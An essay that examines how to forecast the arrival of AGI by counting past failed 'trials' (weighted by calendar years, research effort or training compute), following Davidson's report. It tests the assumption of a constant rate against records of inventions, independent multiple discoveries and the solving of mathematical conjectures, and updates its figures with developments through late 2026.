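### A one in three chance before anyone tried

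With a start date of 5000 BC and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI before 1956 is 32% (139/438) with progress weights, 36% (168/467) with population weights, and 42% (220/519) with growth weights. These are much better than the 96% from counting every year equally, but they are still far too high, since AGI is software and the first digital computer dates from 1945.

Progress weights at least put most of this probability in recent centuries. Using De Long's figures for world output per person, a forecaster in 1800 would have seen 24 failed trials, with another 88 to come before 1956, which gives a 21% chance of AGI in that period. But the nineteenth century's 47 trials come from the growth of the whole economy, including its railways, steelworks and cotton mills, and almost none of that work was an attempt to build a thinking machine. Someone might still defend a small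 chance, since Charles Babbage was designing programmable machines in the 1830s.

One reply is to lower the first-trial probability until the chance before 1956 is acceptably low. The next table shows the first-trial probability needed to bring that chance down to 10%.

| Weighting | First-trial probability needed in 5000 BC | Chance of AGI in the first century after 1956 | Chance of AGI by 2036, after failure up to 2020 |
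|---|---|---|---|
| Technical progress | 1/1,252 | 6.7% | 1.1% |
| Population | 1/1,513 | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Economic growth | 1/1,981 | 4.3% | 0.7% |

This is a possible position, whereas when every year counted equally, no first-trial probability gave sensible forecasts for both periods. All three figures for the first century of research are above 3%, which Davidson considered hard to go below, but far below his estimate of 25%. A forecaster who thinks even a 10% chance before 1956 is too high has to accept a still lower figure for that century. If the chance before 1956 is 5%, growth weighting gives the first century of research only a 2.2% chance.

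If a forecaster agrees with Davidson that in 1956, given all the earlier failures, a year of research had a 1/300 chance of producing AGI, then working backwards through 220 growth-weighted trials gives a first-trial probability of 1/80 in 5000 BC and a 74% chance of AGI before 1956. With progress weights, the chance of AGI before 1956 is 46%. As long as the same unknown chance per unit of general progress applies to both periods, anyone who is fairly optimistic about the research field has to be absurdly optimistic about the millennia before it.

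The other reply is to drop that assumption and use a weight closer to actual research. If a given amount of economic growth before 1956 was only a tenth as likely to produce AGI as the same amount afterwards, because nobody was directing it towards that goal, the 220 trials fall to 22. This gives a 7% chance of AGI before 1956 and a central forecast of 4.0% for 2036. The tenth is a guess, and national accounts can't improve it because they measure how much people produced, not what they were trying to invent. The number of people working on AI would be a closer measure of research, and it would give almost no weight to any year before the 1940s.

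## What happens if trials are counted in research effort instead of years?

In Davidson's central case, counting research effort instead of years doubles the probability of AGI by 2036, from 4% to 8%. The forecaster still has to choose a starting point, now by deciding how much research the field had already done when the count began. A very low estimate gives forecasts as strange as those from starting the count in 5000 BC.

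Research effort is a more direct weight than population or output because it measures attempts. A year with a thousand researchers offers more chances of success than a year with ten. Davidson thinks very early start times make little difference when trials are counted this way, because there were no AI researchers or digital computers before 1940.

### Three ways to count researchers

Davidson compares three definitions of a trial. The simplest is one researcher-year, a year of work by one person. Another treats every 1% increase in the number of researchers at work within a calendar year as a trial, so a year's trials rise with the logarithm of the number of researchers. He prefers to define a trial as a 1% increase in the field's total researcher-years to date.

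The next table applies them to an invented field that grows by 11% a year, from ten researchers in 1956 to about 8,000 in 2020.

| One trial is | Trials in 1956 | Trials in 2020 | Share of all trials up to 2020 that fall in the last ten years | Trials in 2021–2036 for each trial up to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher-year | 10 | About 8,000 | 65% | 4.3 |
| A 1% rise in researchers within a year | About 230 | About 900 | 23% | 0.43 |
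| A 1% rise in total researcher-years | About 10 | About 10 | 16% | 0.25 |

If each researcher-year counts as one trial, the start date is almost irrelevant, because everything before 1980 adds up to little more than 1% of the total. But past failure also has almost no effect on the forecast. Each new year adds about 11% to all the trials so far, so with one virtual success the yearly chance of AGI climbs to about 10% and stays there. After a thousand years of failure by an ever-growing field, the forecaster would be just as confident about the next year. Davidson considers this unreasonable. A footnote in Open Philanthropy's copy of his report adds that this method puts most of the probability into about 20 years, which is far too precise for someone who doesn't know how hard the problem is.

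The definition based on researchers within a year accounts for people duplicating each other's work, but not for problems getting harder as a field advances. Davidson thought its results looked plausible but could find no good theoretical reason for using it. Defining a trial as a 1% rise in total researcher-years accounts for both. It also gives every year the same number of trials as long as the field grows steadily, so it is a natural extension of counting calendar years.

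### Deriving the 1% rule from a growth model

The preferred definition follows from a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δLA^φ.

Here A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects present research. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, and if it is negative, they make further discoveries harder.

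Dividing both sides by A^φ and adding up over all past time gives

A^(1−φ)/(1−φ) = δR,

where R is the total number of researcher-years so far. This step requires φ to be less than 1. Solving for A gives

A = kR^m, with m = 1/(1−φ),

where k is another constant. A 1% increase in R therefore multiplies A by 1.01^m, however large R already is. If φ is 0.5, for example, m is 2, and each 1% increase in total effort raises the level of technology by 2.01%. Davidson then assumes that every 1% increase in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. It follows that every 1% increase in R does too.

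If φ were exactly 1, each researcher-year would raise A by the same percentage, so under the same assumption each researcher-year would count as one trial. Whether a long period of failure should discourage anyone therefore depends on φ.

With φ at 1, twice as many researchers would also make technology grow twice as fast. The evidence is strongly against this. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found research effort rising and research productivity falling sharply across a range of industries, products and firms. Keeping computer chip density doubling at its usual pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022), their figures show research productivity halving every 13 years for the economy as a whole. In the working paper that Davidson used, Bloom, Jones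 and colleagues (2017) explain that growth has stayed exponential only because large increases in research effort have offset the decline.

The chip figures allow a rough estimate of φ. Density doubled about 20 times over about four decades, so its natural logarithm rose by 13.9, while that of the number of researchers rose by 2.9. Steady growth in the model requires 1 − φ to equal 2.9/13.9, or about 0.2, so φ is about 0.8. This is close to 1, but the definition of a trial only requires φ to be below 1.

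*Below the Surface* (2026), a paper on pressures within science, cautions that chipmakers face both physical limits and rising costs, and that the two are hard to separate. The distinction doesn't matter much for counting trials, since either one makes researchers less productive. A better objection is that the evidence comes from other fields, and AI might be different.

The assumption about equal chances is harder to defend than the one about φ, and Davidson says it is not trivial. A forecaster could instead give each absolute increase in A the same chance, which would make later percentage gains much more promising than early ones. Davidson replies that impressive breakthroughs don't seem to become more frequent with each successive 1% of progress, though he bases this on impression rather than measurement.

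### Why the forecast doubles

A forecaster still needs a first-trial probability for the new kind of trial. Davidson derives it from the growth rate of a typical research field. He sets that rate at 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of American researchers from 1930 to 2014, and assigns the usual probability of 1/300 to a year in such a field.

AI research has grown faster than the typical field's 4.3% a year. According to his preferred source, the AI Index for 2019, the number of peer-reviewed AI papers rose by 11.4% a year over two decades. At 11% growth, one year contains as many 1% increases as about two and a half years in a typical field (ln 1.11/ln 1.043 = 2.48). The 64 years up to 2020 then count as 159 typical years of failure, and the 16 years from 2020 to 2036 count as 40. The formula from the earlier sections gives a probability of 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or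 8%.

The growth rate is uncertain, because estimates from papers, conference attendance and headcounts range from 3% to 21%. Those extremes produce forecasts of 3.2% and 11%. If a typical field grows by 8.6% a year instead of 4.3%, Davidson's central figure drops to 5.1%.

### The start date returns as a starting stock

If each 1% increase in a field's total research effort counts as a trial, growing from one researcher-year to two involves as many trials as growing from 100 to 200. Between a starting stock R₀ and a later total R, the number of trials is ln(R/R₀)/ln 1.01, which grows without limit as R₀ approaches zero. A field that started from zero would go through infinitely many trials as soon as research began, and the rule would make immediate success certain.

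Davidson avoids this by assuming that AI technology was already growing steadily in 1956, so some research had come before. In the invented field with ten researchers, steady growth at 11% implies about 96 earlier researcher-years. This is equivalent to extending the growth backwards indefinitely, with one researcher in 1934 and a tenth of a researcher in 1912. The extrapolation isn't a historical record, but it adds little work.

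The next table shows what happens with other stocks. Trials are typical research years, as in the calculation above.

| Researcher-years before 1956 | Failed trials, 1956 to 2020 | Chance of AGI in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 103 | 0.1% | 8.9% |
| 96 (steady growth) | 159 | 0.8% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 212 | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| 1 | 267 | 16% | 6.6% |
| One hour of work | 447 | 44% | 5.0% |

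Each tenfold cut in the starting stock adds about 55 failed trials, as many as moving the start of a calendar count from 1956 to 1901. The forecast for 2036 changes slowly with the stock, so a careless choice distorts it less than counting every year since antiquity would. The forecast for the first year is a better test. If the field began with an hour of work behind it, ten researchers had a 44% chance of building AGI in their first year, which is nearly as bad as Laplace's 50%.

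In the growth model, the stock represents the level of technology in 1956, expressed as the work it would have taken to get there. It therefore includes whatever the field inherited from logic, mathematics and electronics, even from people who didn't call themselves AI researchers. Someone who thinks this inheritance was large should choose a stock of 1,000 or more. A larger stock raises the forecast, because the work done since 1956 is then a smaller percentage increase and counts as fewer failures. In a calendar count, earlier history lowers the forecast instead, because including more years before 1956 adds failures.

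### A first trial that cost one dollar

Davidson also counts trials in computing power. One trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation that anyone has used to develop a single AI system. He would have preferred the total used by the field, but that is harder to measure and predict.

This count has the same problem at the beginning, because the first computation done for AI was an infinite percentage increase. Davidson avoids this by starting with the computation that $1 could buy in 1956. The first trial is the increase from $1 to $1.01, and he assumes that nobody could have built AGI for a dollar.

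He then estimates that the price of computation had fallen 11 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) by 2020. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that set the record that year, cost about $4.6 million to train and used about 3 × 10^23 operations. Together, cheaper computation and higher spending come to 17.7 orders of magnitude, or about 4,090 trials.

To give these trials a probability, Davidson asks how many doublings of computation are equivalent to one doubling of total research. An OpenAI analysis found that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a fixed score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about 5.5 halvings. Total AI research roughly doubled over the same period. Davidson settles on five doublings of computation to one of research. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 per typical year and a start in 1956, the chance of AGI by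 2036 is 6.9% if the largest training run then costs $100 million, and about 12% if it costs $100 billion.

The choice of $1 is arbitrary, as Davidson says. He estimated that starting from $10 or $100 would raise the result by only about one or two percentage points. With the central inputs, starting from $100 raises it by even less, between 0.3 and 0.5 points, because two orders of magnitude are a small part of nearly 18. Uncertainty about old prices has a similarly small effect. Another footnote in Open Philanthropy's copy gives the fall in price as 13.5 orders of magnitude instead of 11, which would lower the result from 6.9% to 6.6%.

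Computation, unlike research effort, has a natural smallest unit: a single operation. By the figures above, a dollar bought about 650,000 operations in 1956. A forecaster who starts from one operation instead gets 6.2%, so the choice of starting stock can distort the forecast only to a limited extent here.

### What the 2021 report concluded

| One trial is | Low estimate for AGI by 2036 | Central | High |
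|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% rise in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% rise in the largest computation | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The central figure for computation is higher than the 6.9% and 12% because Davidson averaged those estimates with ones based on biology, and gave half the weight to late start times tied to the brain's computing power. With the 1956 start and the five-to-one ratio alone, the central figure was about 10%.

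Davidson knew that someone looking at the AI systems of 2020 might feel able to rule out AGI for several years. He suggested that they count the years to 2025 as failures in advance, which lowered his overall estimate from 8.0% to 4.6%. They would have been right about those five years, but the calculation also depended on how quickly the inputs would grow, and computation grew much faster than Davidson had expected.

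### Trials used since 2020

The computation used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold every year since 2020, about 10,000-fold in all, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November). The largest training run with a published estimate is that of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 operations, some 1,700 times as many as GPT-3's.

The next table compares this growth with the growth Davidson allowed for over the whole period from 2020 to 2036. He expected the price of computation to fall a hundredfold in that time and considered several levels of spending.

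| Assumed cost of the largest training run by 2036 | Trials allowed, 2020 to 2036 | Share used by Grok 4 (about 750 trials) | Share used by 10,000-fold growth (about 930 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million (conservative) | 770 | 97% | 120% |
| $1 billion (used in the overall estimate) | 1,000 | 74% | 92% |
| $100 billion (aggressive) | 1,470 | 51% | 63% |

By the trend figure, more trials occurred in six years than the conservative scenario allowed for 16 years, and nearly as many as his central scenario allowed. The last column is approximate because the 10,000-fold increase describes a group of leading models, not GPT-3 in particular.

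Spending explains most of the difference. Epoch AI finds that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, they would grow from GPT-3's $4.6 million to $100 million in about two and a half years. Chips have also improved faster than Davidson assumed. Performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, while his assumed hundredfold fall in the cost of computation over 16 years implies growth of 33% a year.

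Under the five-to-one ratio, these failed trials barely lower the chance that another tenfold increase in computation produces AGI, from 2.2% after GPT-3 to 2.0% after a further 10,000-fold increase. The forecast for the coming decade therefore depends mainly on how many trials that decade will contain. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026 and computation keeps growing fivefold a year, the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 12%.

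That pace may be hard to keep up. By Epoch AI's count, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year, and the largest training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips forever. Longer training runs have also contributed about a third of the increase since 2018, but Epoch AI expects lengthening them to stop being worthwhile at around nine months, a limit that the leading systems should reach in about 2027. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7.5%.

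When trials are measured by researchers' work, the count has probably risen much less. If the field kept growing at 11% a year, the years from 2021 to 2026 added 15 typical years of failure, and the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 5.0%. Even if growth jumped to 20% a year in 2021, those six years added only 18, because new researchers take time to add much to a total that goes back to 1956.

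Counting people becomes misleading, however, once AI systems do some of the research, because L in the growth model stands for research work, whoever does it, and a headcount would miss some trials. If AI systems did as much research in 2027 as the field had done in its whole history, the total would double, and that year would count as more than 16 typical years. Yet the rule would still give AGI only about a 3% chance of arriving that year.

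### Forecasts in late 2026

Many people who follow AI closely now expect AGI far sooner than these calculations suggest. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who has interviewed the heads of most of the large AI companies, predicts in The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Counting trials in computation, and assuming fivefold growth continues, gives about a 5% chance of AGI by then.

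Paul Christiano, who took part in the dispute over ancient growth rates, expects even faster change. He gives a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, according to Patel's summary, which thezvi reproduces in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. The blog's author, Zvi Mowshowitz, is slightly more cautious. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the baseline.

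Others expect a longer wait. Scott Alexander's mid-2026 Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 for AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the time-invariant rule, has also argued publicly for a comparatively long wait. With a 1956 start, that rule would give a 50% chance by 2096.

These forecasters' definitions vary, and Alexander's sets a lower bar than Davidson's, but the differences are too small to explain the gap. The forecasters rely on what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving, the evidence Davidson deliberately left out.

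A forecaster can at least use the rule to estimate how strong that evidence needs to be. If trials are counted in computation, with fivefold growth, the rule gives about a 10% chance of AGI by 2034. Raising that to Alexander's 50% requires evidence about nine times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. Starting from the 2.1% that calendar years give requires evidence about 46 times as likely. Evidence of either strength is not extraordinary when it includes direct observation of the technology, so a forecaster can accept Davidson's arithmetic and still think AGI is close.

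### Is 2026 a failed trial?

Some people say that AGI is already here. *Well, That Happened Fast*, by treeofwoe, quotes an early 2026 comment in *Nature* that "the long-standing problem of creating AGI has been solved". It also quotes the venture capital firm Sequoia, which calls AI agents that can work on long tasks "functionally AGI".

Both use looser definitions than Davidson's. The *Nature* comment starts from the informal standard of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and appeals to what Alan Turing would have accepted. Davidson requires human-level work on virtually any cognitive task at no greater cost, which excludes software that costs more than an expert or needs one to correct its work.

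By that standard, 2026 counts as a failed trial unless something changes in its last weeks. In October, Patel, one of the most optimistic forecasters, still placed systems that match humans across all cognitive domains "a couple years away", according to Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026). AI abilities also remain uneven. In late November, thezvi reported in *AI #196* a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Anthropic's Claude and a human co-author, but also called AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing.

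Companies may have stronger unreleased systems, which makes the verdict slightly less certain. The verdict will also get harder to reach as software does fewer tasks badly, because people will disagree about how many exceptions "virtually any" allows. A calendar count reflects none of this, because it counts 2026 as one more failure with the same weight as 1957.

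## Does the record of past inventions show a constant rate of any kind?

The number of inventions per year has not been constant in the lists that researchers have compiled. On one long list, the yearly number per person was roughly steady from about 1700 to 1950, but not before or after. The number per researcher has not been constant either, because research productivity has fallen steeply. The best candidate for a constant rate came from mathematics, where about one in 170 open conjectures was solved each year until AI systems began solving them much faster.

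### Basic innovations since 1764

Economists first counted inventions to test a theory about the business cycle. Joseph Schumpeter argued in the 1930s that major innovations drive long swings in the economy, and some of his followers concluded that such innovations come in clusters about 50 years apart. To detect clusters, researchers usually model a record without clusters as a Poisson process, in which events happen independently at some average rate. If the rate is constant, the yearly count varies around a fixed mean, and its variance equals that mean.

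Silverberg and Verspagen (2003), in *Breaking the waves*, tested a long list of "basic" innovations against this standard. They merged two earlier lists, counting each innovation once and using the earlier date when the lists disagreed. De Groot and Franses (2005), who used the same data in *Cycles in basic innovations*, report that the merged list covers 1764 to 1976, with between zero and eight innovations a year.

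A constant yearly rate does not fit the record. Silverberg's review *Long Waves* (2003) reports that earlier tests on several such lists found the rate growing by 0.5% to 1% a year. De Groot and Franses estimated growth of 1.05% a year. Their trend implies about 0.3 basic innovations a year in the 1760s and about 2.8 a year in the 1970s. It gives about 20 innovations in the first 50 years, whereas a constant rate with the same total over the whole period would give about 55.

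A smooth trend does not fully fit the record either. Silverberg and Verspagen got a better fit with a curved trend and a rate that also varied at random from year to year. They found some clustering, but no regular cycle and no sign that one cluster leads to another. *Breaking the Waves* concludes that economists who explained long waves by clusters of innovations had "stretched the statistical evidence too far."

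De Groot and Franses found cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years, but they tried 66 cycle lengths and kept the ones that fitted best. Two of the five are not statistically significant, and the 213 years of data contain only three and a half 61-year cycles.

The growth rate helps in choosing a start time. If each year from 1956 onwards counts as one trial, and the weight of earlier years shrinks by 0.5% to 1% for each year further back, then all of history before 1956 adds only 100 to 200 trials, however early the count begins. Davidson's central forecast for AGI by 2036 then becomes 2.8% to 3.3%. The invented "fast decline" used earlier falls within this range, since halving the weight every century means shrinking it by 0.7% a year. But the calculation extends a trend from two centuries of data over thousands of years.

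The list gives every innovation equal weight, and its compilers had to decide which ones were basic. These weaknesses affect the exact size of the trend more than its direction.

Silverberg also describes a finding that innovation in a given year was almost unrelated to productivity growth that year but was an excellent predictor of growth 20 to 30 years later, because new technologies take time to spread. Davidson's economic weights, which are based on growth in output per person, may therefore credit each year with inventions made a generation earlier. Over 7,000 years this hardly changes the total, but it could move some trials from before 1956 to after it.

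### Innovations per person since the Middle Ages

World population grew slightly more than fivefold between 1764 and 1976, or about 0.8% a year. That is within the range of estimates for the growth of basic innovations, so the number of basic innovations per person may have stayed about the same. Davidson assumes this when weighting by population.

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, tested the rate per person over a longer period in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005). He took 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology. He divided the number of events in each year by world population and fitted a bell-shaped curve, adjusted for population growth, to the years from 1453 to 2003. The next table uses his formula and population figures from his sources.

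| Year | Events per billion people | Events in the whole world |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| 1700 | 10 | 6 |
| 1800 | 14 | 13 |
| 1873 (peak per person) | 16 | 21 |
| 1900 | 16 | 26 |
| 1950 | 13 | 34 |
| 2000 | 6 | 36 |

If people had been equally inventive in every period, the middle column would be constant. It stays between 10 and 16 from 1700 to 1950, which is fairly steady for such rough data. But the figure for 1500 is about a quarter of the peak, and the figure for 2000 is less than 40% of it.

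Huebner concluded that technology was approaching an economic limit. He estimated that it had reached 85% of that limit by 2004 and would reach 95% in 2038. He also suggested that the limit might be the human brain, in which case inventions such as artificial intelligence could raise the rate again.

Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, argues that innovators are a declining share of the world's population, so Huebner's average per person could fall even if innovators were as productive as ever. Huebner recognised that many people lived in poor, fast-growing countries that contributed little to new technology, so he also examined American patents per American. That rate peaked in 1916, but its later recovery also complicates his case. Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, notes that it had halved by 1985 and then risen to 75% of its peak by 1999.

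The futurist John Smart objected that much modern innovation goes unseen. Arthur's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005), a reprint of a *New Scientist* article, gives Smart's example of the computation used to design and build a car. Huebner answered that if chroniclers of technology don't notice an innovation, it is probably minor. This defines innovation by what chroniclers notice, when the dispute is about whether what they notice is a good measure of innovation.

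Even so, the list gives a total close to Davidson's. It contains 8,583 events, including those before the Middle Ages. Huebner's curve puts about 1,830 of them between 1956 and 2003, an average of 39 a year. At that rate, the remaining 6,750 events would take about 170 years, compared with 168 trials from Davidson's population weights.

### The same question with Wikipedia

A much larger list contradicts Huebner's. In *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026) used language models to find Wikipedia articles about technological innovations and record when and where each one first worked. They collected 54,079 innovations, from the earliest hunting weapons to 1999, and found that innovations per person have "increased tremendously over the very long run".

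If that is right, weighting by population counts ancient years too heavily. But it did not rise everywhere. It has climbed for two centuries in the United States, but it has stagnated in Britain since the first industrial revolution and fell in Germany and France after the Second World War.

Where inventions came from is a greater problem for a constant rate per person. Over the last three centuries, one or two countries with less than a tenth of the world's people produced half of its innovations. A worldwide headcount weights everyone equally, even though most people elsewhere invented little of what reached the list. Their work may still have supported those inventions in ways that Wikipedia doesn't record.

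The main doubt about this list is whether Wikipedia covers all periods equally well. Buera and colleagues compared it with patents and found good agreement across countries, but only for recent decades, and no such check exists for antiquity.

### What later historians leave out

Historians can only list inventions that left a trace. A Roman craftsman's improvement to a kiln may have disappeared with the workshop, while a small improvement to a rocket engine in 1985 probably has a published report. This bias makes innovation appear to accelerate. If the chance that an invention reaches a modern list halves with every century of age, a constant true rate will look like growth of 0.7% a year, which is within the range Silverberg reports for basic innovations.

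Forgetting on that scale is unlikely for major innovations since 1764, because patents, newspapers and company records survive in large numbers. It is quite possible for ancient times, so a gap early in a list of inventions is weak evidence that nobody was inventing then.

Other biases work in the opposite direction. A single book has limited space, so its author may give each decade a similar number of entries even when the number of inventors has multiplied. The number of events per year on Huebner's curve rose only 1.7-fold between 1873 and 2000, while population rose more than fourfold. People could have become less inventive, or the authors could have become more selective. The authors were not always selective, though, since Huebner found 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions. He thought that removing such repetition would make the recent decline steeper.

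The most recent years of a list are especially unreliable because historians need time to recognise which inventions mattered, which is why Buera and colleagues stopped at 1999. Borrowed lists create further problems. Gerhard Mensch, who started much of the debate about clusters, relied on an existing collection of cases. Silverberg notes that this collection was never meant to be a representative sample and was more about inventions than their introduction to the market.

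### Inventions made more than once

Several people have often independently made the same new invention within a few years of each other. This evidence depends less on how well historians cover each century. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 examples. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus in the late seventeenth century, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876.

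Such coincidences are hard to explain if the chance of an invention was constant since antiquity. For the telephone to take from 5000 BC to 1876 to invent, its yearly chance would have to be roughly 1/7,000. The chance of a second, independent inventor within five years of the first would then be about 0.07%. If all inventions were like this, 148 such pairs would require more than 200,000 inventions, almost four times as many as Buera and colleagues found in all of history.

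Now suppose the chance was near zero until people had the necessary materials and knowledge, then rose to one in five a year. The chance of a second invention within five years would be 67%, and pairs would be common.

The sociologist Robert Merton later studied 264 multiple discoveries. Two people or groups made the discovery in 179 cases, three in 51, and four in 17. The historian Derek de Solla Price pointed out that these numbers are roughly what chance would produce if each discovery, once within reach, had one independent discoverer on average. Under that model, about a quarter of discoveries would have more than one discoverer, and over a third would have none, at least for a while.

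These collections are not random samples, because their compilers were looking for multiples. Some of the pairs were not the same invention, and some inventors had heard of each other's work. The argument still holds if many of the cases are discarded. Even if only 15 of Ogburn and Thomas's 148 cases were genuine, a constant chance of 1/7,000 a year would require about 21,000 inventions to produce them.

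### Two transformative technologies

One of Davidson's four reference classes for the first-trial probability consists of a much rarer kind of event, developments that transformed work and society. Davidson assumed that there had been two, and that the chance of another in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. This gave a yearly chance of about 1/130. He treated it as an upper limit for AGI, because AGI is less likely to arrive in a given year than a transformative technology of any kind.

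Two events at a rate of 1/130 imply about 260 modern years' worth of progress, which is similar to his other weighted counts of 203 to 284 trials between 5000 BC and 2020. Without this weighting, the rate would be only about 1/6,000, assuming the two events were farming and industrialisation and every calendar year since about 10,000 BC counted equally. With a 1956 start and one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/130 gives a 7.7% chance of AGI by 2036, while 1/6,000 gives 0.26%.

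Two events are far too few to test whether the rate per unit of progress is constant. Even if the rate is constant, two events in 260 weighted years give a 95% confidence interval of about 1/1,100 to 1/36 per weighted year. The number of events is also debatable. Davidson acknowledged that there may be no past development with an impact comparable to AGI's, in which case the record contains no successes from which to calculate a rate.

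Davidson used another reference class to check that his method would not predict too many revolutions at once. He supposed that scientific fields were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020, and expected fewer than half of one to arrive within ten years. Ten technologies over ten years make 100 yearly chances, so the chance for each technology was below 1/200 per year. His corresponding limit on the first-trial probability was 1/100, which is consistent with the yearly figure if each field had already failed for about 100 years. He put very little trust in the precise numbers.

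### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

Mathematical conjectures avoid two of the problems with lists of inventions, because we usually know when a conjecture was proposed and can see which ones are still unresolved. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a study by the research group AI Impacts, which collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when each was proposed and, if applicable, resolved, and updated the list in 2020.

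Many of the conjectures were still open, and averaging the times to solution would have left out the hardest ones, so the researchers used the Kaplan–Meier method. For each age at which a conjecture was solved, they took all the conjectures that had stayed open until that age and calculated the share that were not solved then. Multiplying these shares up to a given age gives the fraction of conjectures still open at that age. A conjecture that is still open counts up to its present age and then drops out.

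The resulting curve closely follows an exponential decline with a half-life of 117 years. Dividing the natural logarithm of 2 by 117 gives a yearly chance of 1/169, which is the source of Davidson's figure of about 1/170.

An exponential decline means that a conjecture open for 10 years has the same chance of being solved next year as one open for 200. This is surprising because, if some conjectures are much harder than others, mathematicians should solve the easier ones first, and the rate should fall among those that remain. Davidson's formula with one virtual success describes such a fall. With the same half-life, it leaves 20% of conjectures open after 468 years, while the exponential curve leaves 6%.

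Notable conjectures may be about equally hard, or growing numbers of mathematicians may have made up for the difficulty of the old problems. The sample could also have produced the pattern. Bergal warns that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make old conjectures look easier than they were. She also notes that especially hard conjectures may be more notable, and that some of the data are sparse.

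The study also measures time by each conjecture's age, not by calendar year, so it combines the tenth year of a problem posed in 1700 with the tenth year of one posed in 1990. A good exponential fit therefore doesn't show that mathematicians solved problems at the same rate in both centuries.

The rate also depends heavily on the sample and method. For the 206 open conjectures in Sempere's experiment, a 1/169 chance of being solved each year predicts about four solutions in three years and 12 in ten. Laplace's rule, which gives new conjectures a much higher chance, predicted about three times as many.

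### Mathematics in 2026

AI systems then changed the rate. The mathematician Paul Erdős left many open problems, and *AI for mathematics* (Dahlgren, 2026) reports that AI tools had helped to solve about 50 of them by late March, some with almost no human involvement. If 1,000 of his problems had been open, each with a yearly chance of 1/170 of being solved, about six would have been solved a year, and 50 would have taken eight and a half years.

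At first these were mostly easy cases. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao said that AI models were good at searching long lists for "low-hanging fruit" and that their successes were scattered among many unreported failures. The yearly rate may have been low in the past partly because nobody had spent much time on some of these problems. A system that tries every problem on a list can solve the neglected easy ones in a single pass. The rate should then fall until a better system arrives.

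Within months, better systems solved problems that people had worked on. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be the same distance apart. Mathematicians thought they knew roughly how fast the maximum grows as points are added. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*, an internal OpenAI model proved them wrong by finding an infinite family of arrangements with substantially more such pairs than they had expected.

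Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that on August 1 OpenAI announced ten more mathematical advances by its then-unreleased model Astra, including solutions to three more Erdős problems. In late November, Zvi Mowshowitz reported a proof by Claude and a human co-author that settled the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859.

With a half-life of 117 years, 62% of conjectures should still be open after 80 years and 37% after 167, so the age of these problems is not remarkable. But a constant rate doesn't fit the record, because so many of the solutions came so close together.

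There was also a multiple discovery of the kind Ogburn and Thomas collected. Epoch AI had added a set of open problems to its FrontierMath benchmark in February, and Dahlgren reports that models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all produced solutions to the same one, a problem about hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points). The models may not have been fully independent, since they were trained on much of the same mathematics. But we would expect several solutions to an open problem when a new method suddenly makes it solvable.

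A forecaster who averages over the whole record will be slow to notice such a change. Suppose mathematicians have solved 100 conjectures in a combined 17,000 years of waiting, a rate of 1/170 per year. AI systems then solve 20 of the 150 that remain in one year. The rate for that year is 1/7.5, but the average over the whole record rises only to 1/143. Using this average, the forecaster would expect about one of the remaining 130 conjectures to be solved in the next year. If the new rate continued, about 17 would be.

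## Which start time should a forecaster choose, and must the probability jump at that date?

Mathematicians could see the rate of solutions jump in 2026 because they knew how many conjectures people had solved before. Nobody has built AGI, so a forecaster can't look for a jump in a record of successes and has to use other evidence to decide when the chance of success became large enough to count. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, every start date from 1945 to 2000 gives nearly the same forecast, and 1956 is the best justified of them. The date matters much more to a forecaster who thinks AGI is fairly easy.

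### The case for each date

The three centuries of failure between 1650 and the computer are almost no evidence of how hard AGI is to build, because no one had a machine to carry out the calculations. The argument for starting in 1650 is that philosophers had by then conceived of the goal. Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that reasoning is a kind of reckoning, and others tried to turn rational thought into a system of symbols.

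The first digital computer removed that obstacle in 1945. A forecaster who wants to start counting as soon as the chance was above zero would naturally choose that year, although very few people were then trying to make the new machines think.

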